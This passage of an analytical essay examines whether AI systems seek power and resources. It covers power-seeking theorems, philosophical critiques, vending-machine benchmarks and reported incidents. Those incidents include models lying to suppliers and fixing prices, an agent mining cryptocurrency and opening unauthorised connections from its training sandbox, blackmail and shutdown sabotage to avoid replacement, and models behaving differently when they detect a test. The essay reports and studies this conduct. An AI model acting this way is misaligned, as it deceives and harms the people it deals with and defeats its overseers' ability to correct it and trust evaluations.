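where d is the most that the hill's own condition can matter to the agent. For an agent indifferent to the hill, d is 0. If the agent can make paperclips worth 100 without the ore and 130 with it, and the hill matters by at most 20, then 130 is greater than 120 and every optimal plan mines the hill. If the hill matters by up to 40, the theorem no longer guarantees this.

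The paper also describes a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and gives one unit of energy, or use a unit to change a 0 to a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in certain regions, and the contents of the other regions don't count. If a region that counts is 0000 and one that doesn't is 1011, the best plan is to burn all four bits of the second region, solely for their energy, and use that energy to turn the first into 1111.

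Critics had raised several objections to Omohundro's argument before this paper. Some said that nobody can predict what a superintelligent system would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that a person can predict that a much stronger chess program will win without being able to predict its moves. Others suggested that powerful systems would trade with people because trade benefits both sides. In the model, an agent trades only while it gains more by trading than by taking. A third objection was that the universe has so many resources that an AI would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent with plentiful resources elsewhere would still take nearby ones, unless taking them used up more resources than it gained.

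A real mine fits the theorem's condition about cost poorly, because it is expensive, needs permits and faces long delays. An agent that wanted copper, and had no more power than an ordinary company, would usually do better to buy it. The theorem is a reason for alarm only if an agent is so capable that mining costs it little and nobody can make it pay for the damage.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent always finds the best plan, which no real program can do. They write that the result may have little bearing on which strategies a limited algorithm will find, and doesn't show that powerful AI systems are necessarily dangerous.

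### Counting the goals that favour keeping options open

A small calculation shows how a preference for keeping options open can arise without anyone choosing it. Suppose an agent must either switch itself off, which leads only to outcome A, or stay on, which lets it pick later between B and C. Suppose also that the values of A, B and C are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so that the agent might have any of a wide range of goals.

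By symmetry, each of the three outcomes is equally likely to have the highest value. Switching off is best only if A has the highest value, which has probability 1/3, so staying on is best with probability 2/3. If staying on kept 99 outcomes open, that probability would be 99/100. The calculation does not depend on the agent valuing its own survival.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved more general results of this kind. They model the environment as a set of states, with actions that move the agent from one to another. A goal is a reward for each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible return. Their measure of the power that a state gives the agent is

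POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of (best return from s − reward at s)

As in DreamerV3's training, γ sets how much later rewards count. The formula leaves out the reward at s because the agent is already there and has no control over it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent in a state it can never leave collects the same reward forever, so the state's POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. If the agent can instead either stay for good or move once to another state and stay there, it gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. This 2/3 is an average reward, while the 2/3 in the earlier example is a probability.

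Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the assumed spread of goals. If the agent's only goal is to reach the state it can never leave, that state gives it the most power by this measure. They address this by counting which outcomes are best when the rewards are swapped among them. There are six ways to assign values of 3, 2 and 1 to outcomes A, B and C. A is best in two of them, and B or C is best in the other four. So whatever the set of values, most rearrangements favour staying on.

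"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that in many environments where an agent can be shut down or destroyed, the optimal policy for most reward functions keeps a range of options available. When the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, it also tends to move toward states from which it can reach the most final states.

The proof applies to optimal policies. Turner and colleagues expect later work to extend the theory to learned policies, and make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends part of the theory to policies within a fixed margin of optimal. This extension covers trained agents only if they come close to optimal, and the agents that never built a rocket in Factoriax were far from it.

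### Training does not draw goals at random

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that theorems like these fall well short of showing that AI systems would seek enough power to threaten humanity. A central difficulty is that developers shape a system's goals rather than choosing them at random. They reward some behaviour and penalise the rest, and they can reward stopping when a task is finished. If 95 per cent of the systems trained this way valued being switched off above the alternatives, staying on would be the best choice for only 5 per cent of them, and the 2/3 figure would be irrelevant. Counting rearrangements doesn't avoid the problem, because the developers may reliably produce one of the minority that favour switching off.

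Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, accepts random goals for the sake of argument in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) and still finds less convergence than Bostrom claimed. He finds that rational agents with random goals lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their current desires and give them more choices later, but he finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. Money often gives its owner more choices later, but getting it takes time and can close off other options, as when a company commits to one mine for 16 years.

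Gallow gives the example of a system whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would only delay the milk. The system might still gather them afterwards to make sure it had delivered the milk, like the system that keeps counting its million paperclips. Giving it a ten-minute deadline would remove that incentive too.

A stronger reply to both philosophers is that training doesn't reliably install the goal the developers intend either. It rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Suppose engineers reward a flotation controller when the assays show high recovery. A controller that aims for high recovery and one that aims for high assay results will earn the same score until the second gets a chance to influence the sampling. This is close to Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story.

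That reply weakens the objection but doesn't restore the 2/3. An unintended goal would still be a product of training, so it would probably relate to the task, and it might be as limited as the goal of fetching milk. Nobody has a good way to estimate what share of unintended goals would be open-ended.

People might also give a system an open-ended goal on purpose, rather than by accident in training. For example, a company might tell an agent to make as much money as possible, and resources would help it do that. It seems fair to read the theorems as giving good reason to expect that a system will take resources if it plans well, has an open-ended goal and can take them easily. Experiments are needed to find out how far present systems meet those conditions.

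### When the instruction is to make money

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, tested whether language models could run a simulated vending machine. They point out that acquiring capital is useful for legitimate work but also necessary in many scenarios where AI becomes dangerous. Each model started with $500 and paid $2 a day for the machine's location. It searched for suppliers, ordered stock by email and set prices. A second agent took the place of a person or robot, carrying out simulated physical tasks such as filling the shelves.

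A program calculated the customers' purchases from a base level of sales, a reference price and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. In its simplest form, the calculation is

sales = base sales × (1 + elasticity × relative difference from the reference price)

Suppose a drink has base sales of 6 a day, a reference price of $2 and an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price by 25 per cent, to $2.50, cuts sales to 6 × (1 − 0.375) = 3.75 a day. If each drink costs $1 wholesale, daily profit falls from $6.00 to $5.63. The program also adjusted sales for the weather, the season and the variety of products.

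The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. The one person who tried the task worked for five hours and ended with $844. But the model's worst run ended with $476. In a run that lasted about 18 simulated days, the model acted as if its order had arrived when it had not, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the $2 fees continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

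A harder version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and is scored only on the money in the bank at the end. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The prompt gives the model the main goal of maximising its profits and bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models in September. The latest scores come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a November report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

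| Model | Average final balance | Profit after subtracting the initial $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | $15,984 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $15,015 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $13,928 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $10,682 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $10,037 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | $9,128 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,735 |

The leaderboard lists a margin of $1,074 either way for Astra's score, so the $970 gap between the top two may be chance. The general improvement is clear, as Grok 4.3 had finished with an average of $35, less than it started with. But the models still make far less than a good strategy could, which is probably about $206 a day for 302 days, or $62,000.

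Results are worse in a larger business. In *AutoVend* (2026), one agent manages 20 vending machines in factories, offices and other places, with a shared warehouse and a charge for every restocking visit. Four of the five language model agents did worse than handwritten rules for managing stock. As with the rocket in Factoriax, explicit programming beat most of the learning systems at a task that people can describe exactly.

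AI agents can also do worse running a real shop than a simulated one. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal let two Claude agents run a vending kiosk in the newspaper's offices in December 2025, one as manager and the other as chief executive. The business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. This was one trial, and the models that now lead Vending-Bench 2 are newer.

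These tests give fairly strong evidence that models can recognise that money is useful and earn some with suitable tools. They give no evidence about where a goal would come from, because the prompt supplies it. The sums are also tiny compared with the cost of a mine. Paying for KoBold's $2.3 billion mine would take a year's profit from about 144,000 vending machines, each as profitable as Gemini 4 Carbon's.

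### Methods that nobody asked for

Even when a person sets the goal, the model may choose its own methods. Andon Labs found that all three models it added in September deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed it had made the number up. This rules out ordinary mistakes, which are common.

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had agreed with one supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that it used to pay the lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, so the deception could continue after the original exchange had left its context.

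Some models also colluded against customers. In a version of the test where several models run machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing agreement in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part.

This behaviour is instrumental, because a false quote is useful only for getting a lower price. It also resembles the earlier case of the agent that cheated in Factorio. But dishonesty wasn't necessary for a high score, since Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned more than all three models that did. Training differences therefore seem to matter a great deal, as critics of the theorems would expect.

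### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

In the vending tests, a person asked for money, but *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, contains the best-known report of an agent gathering resources that nobody had asked for. The team was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, an agent for programming tasks. ROME practised in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside.

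A security system at Alibaba Cloud reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Some of the network traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations in return for digital money. There were also attempts to reach internal systems. The developers first suspected an ordinary problem, such as a badly configured network or an outside attack.

The violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The developers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the logs, they saw the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic. It had diverted some of the processors meant for its training to mining and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. According to the developers, the agent had not been asked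 to do any of this and did not need to for any of its tasks.

They call the events "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. This interpretation is less certain than the events themselves. Their passage on the incident gives no count of how often the mining occurred and quotes none of the agent's reasoning.

Press reports suggested motives for the mining that the developers' account doesn't establish. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* called it a "side hustle", as if the agent wanted an income. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the incident to warnings that powerful AI systems would seek real-world power because it helps with whatever they are doing.

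Mining would be instrumental only if the money helped the agent with some other goal, and it is hard to see which. ROME's reward came from completing tasks, and mining took processors away from its training. The account contains no mention of any attempt to spend the proceeds, on more computing power or anything else.

Other explanations are possible. Public code and forums contain many instructions for setting up mining software on rented computers. An agent trained on such text, and trying out many actions during reinforcement learning, might follow those instructions without any further purpose. Alternatively, software the agent installed for a task may have contained a hidden mining program. The logs would still show the agent starting the step that led to the mining, even though an outsider had planned it. A hidden program seems less likely to explain the unauthorised connection as well,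 but one tampered package could have caused both the connection and the mining.

More detailed records could help decide between these explanations. If the proceeds went to an account used by known malware, the agent probably installed that malware unknowingly. If the agent's reasoning mentioned buying computing power, the case for an instrumental goal would be much stronger. An increase in mining as training went on would suggest that the reward was somehow encouraging it.

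The developers reported the incident themselves even though it was embarrassing, which is some reason to believe it happened roughly as they describe. They responded by adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data, and Axios reports that they also tightened the restrictions on the model. The incident mainly concerns the last two of the five premises. The agent had the means to take computing power, and nothing stopped it immediately. It is still unknown whether the agent had a goal that the money would serve.

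### Controlled tests

An experiment could test for an instrumental goal directly by changing only whether a resource is useful. Suppose an agent can take extra computing time without permission during a task. The extra time would help in half of the runs and make no difference in the other half. If the agent takes it in 30 of 100 runs where it helps and 5 of 100 where it doesn't, then it usually takes the time because it is useful. If it takes the time in 30 of 100 runs either way, a habit copied from the training text is a better explanation. The same comparison would have helped explain ROME's behavior.

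The best-known experiments on instrumental goals in language models concern self-preservation rather than money. In 2025 Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email without telling them to protect themselves. Each model read messages showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and models from several other companies did so in about 80 per cent or more.

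The rates were high partly because Anthropic deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. The results show that a model can work out such a plan and act on it, but not how often a similar situation would arise in ordinary use. In another test that year, Palisade Research had OpenAI's o3 solve a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even though it had been told to allow it. It may have been trying to preserve itself, or reinforcement learning may have rewarded it for getting around anything that stopped it from finishing a task.

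Another difficulty is that models may recognise a test. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was being tested. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control what the model believed.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, changed the information the model received. The task offered Claude Fable 5.2 an obvious but forbidden shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7 per cent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference, with 57 per cent before and 53 per cent after. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice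 describes the findings as very tentative. The shortcuts were also ways to get a better score, so the result concerns cheating more than resources.

Recognising a test can also make a model do worse. In Vending-Bench 2, Fable 5.2 remembered the paper that describes how the simulation sets elasticities, reference prices and base sales. According to 新智元's report of Andon Labs' findings, it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it paid about 40 per cent more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the model's low score to this caution, but the score could still understate how much money the model would make in a business it believed was real.

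Anthropic has tried to measure how often being tested affects a model's choices by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 32 per cent for Opus 5, the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices changed. If the choices became more cautious, as with peralice's shortcuts, an audit that finds little resource-seeking may underestimate how much the model would do outside a test.
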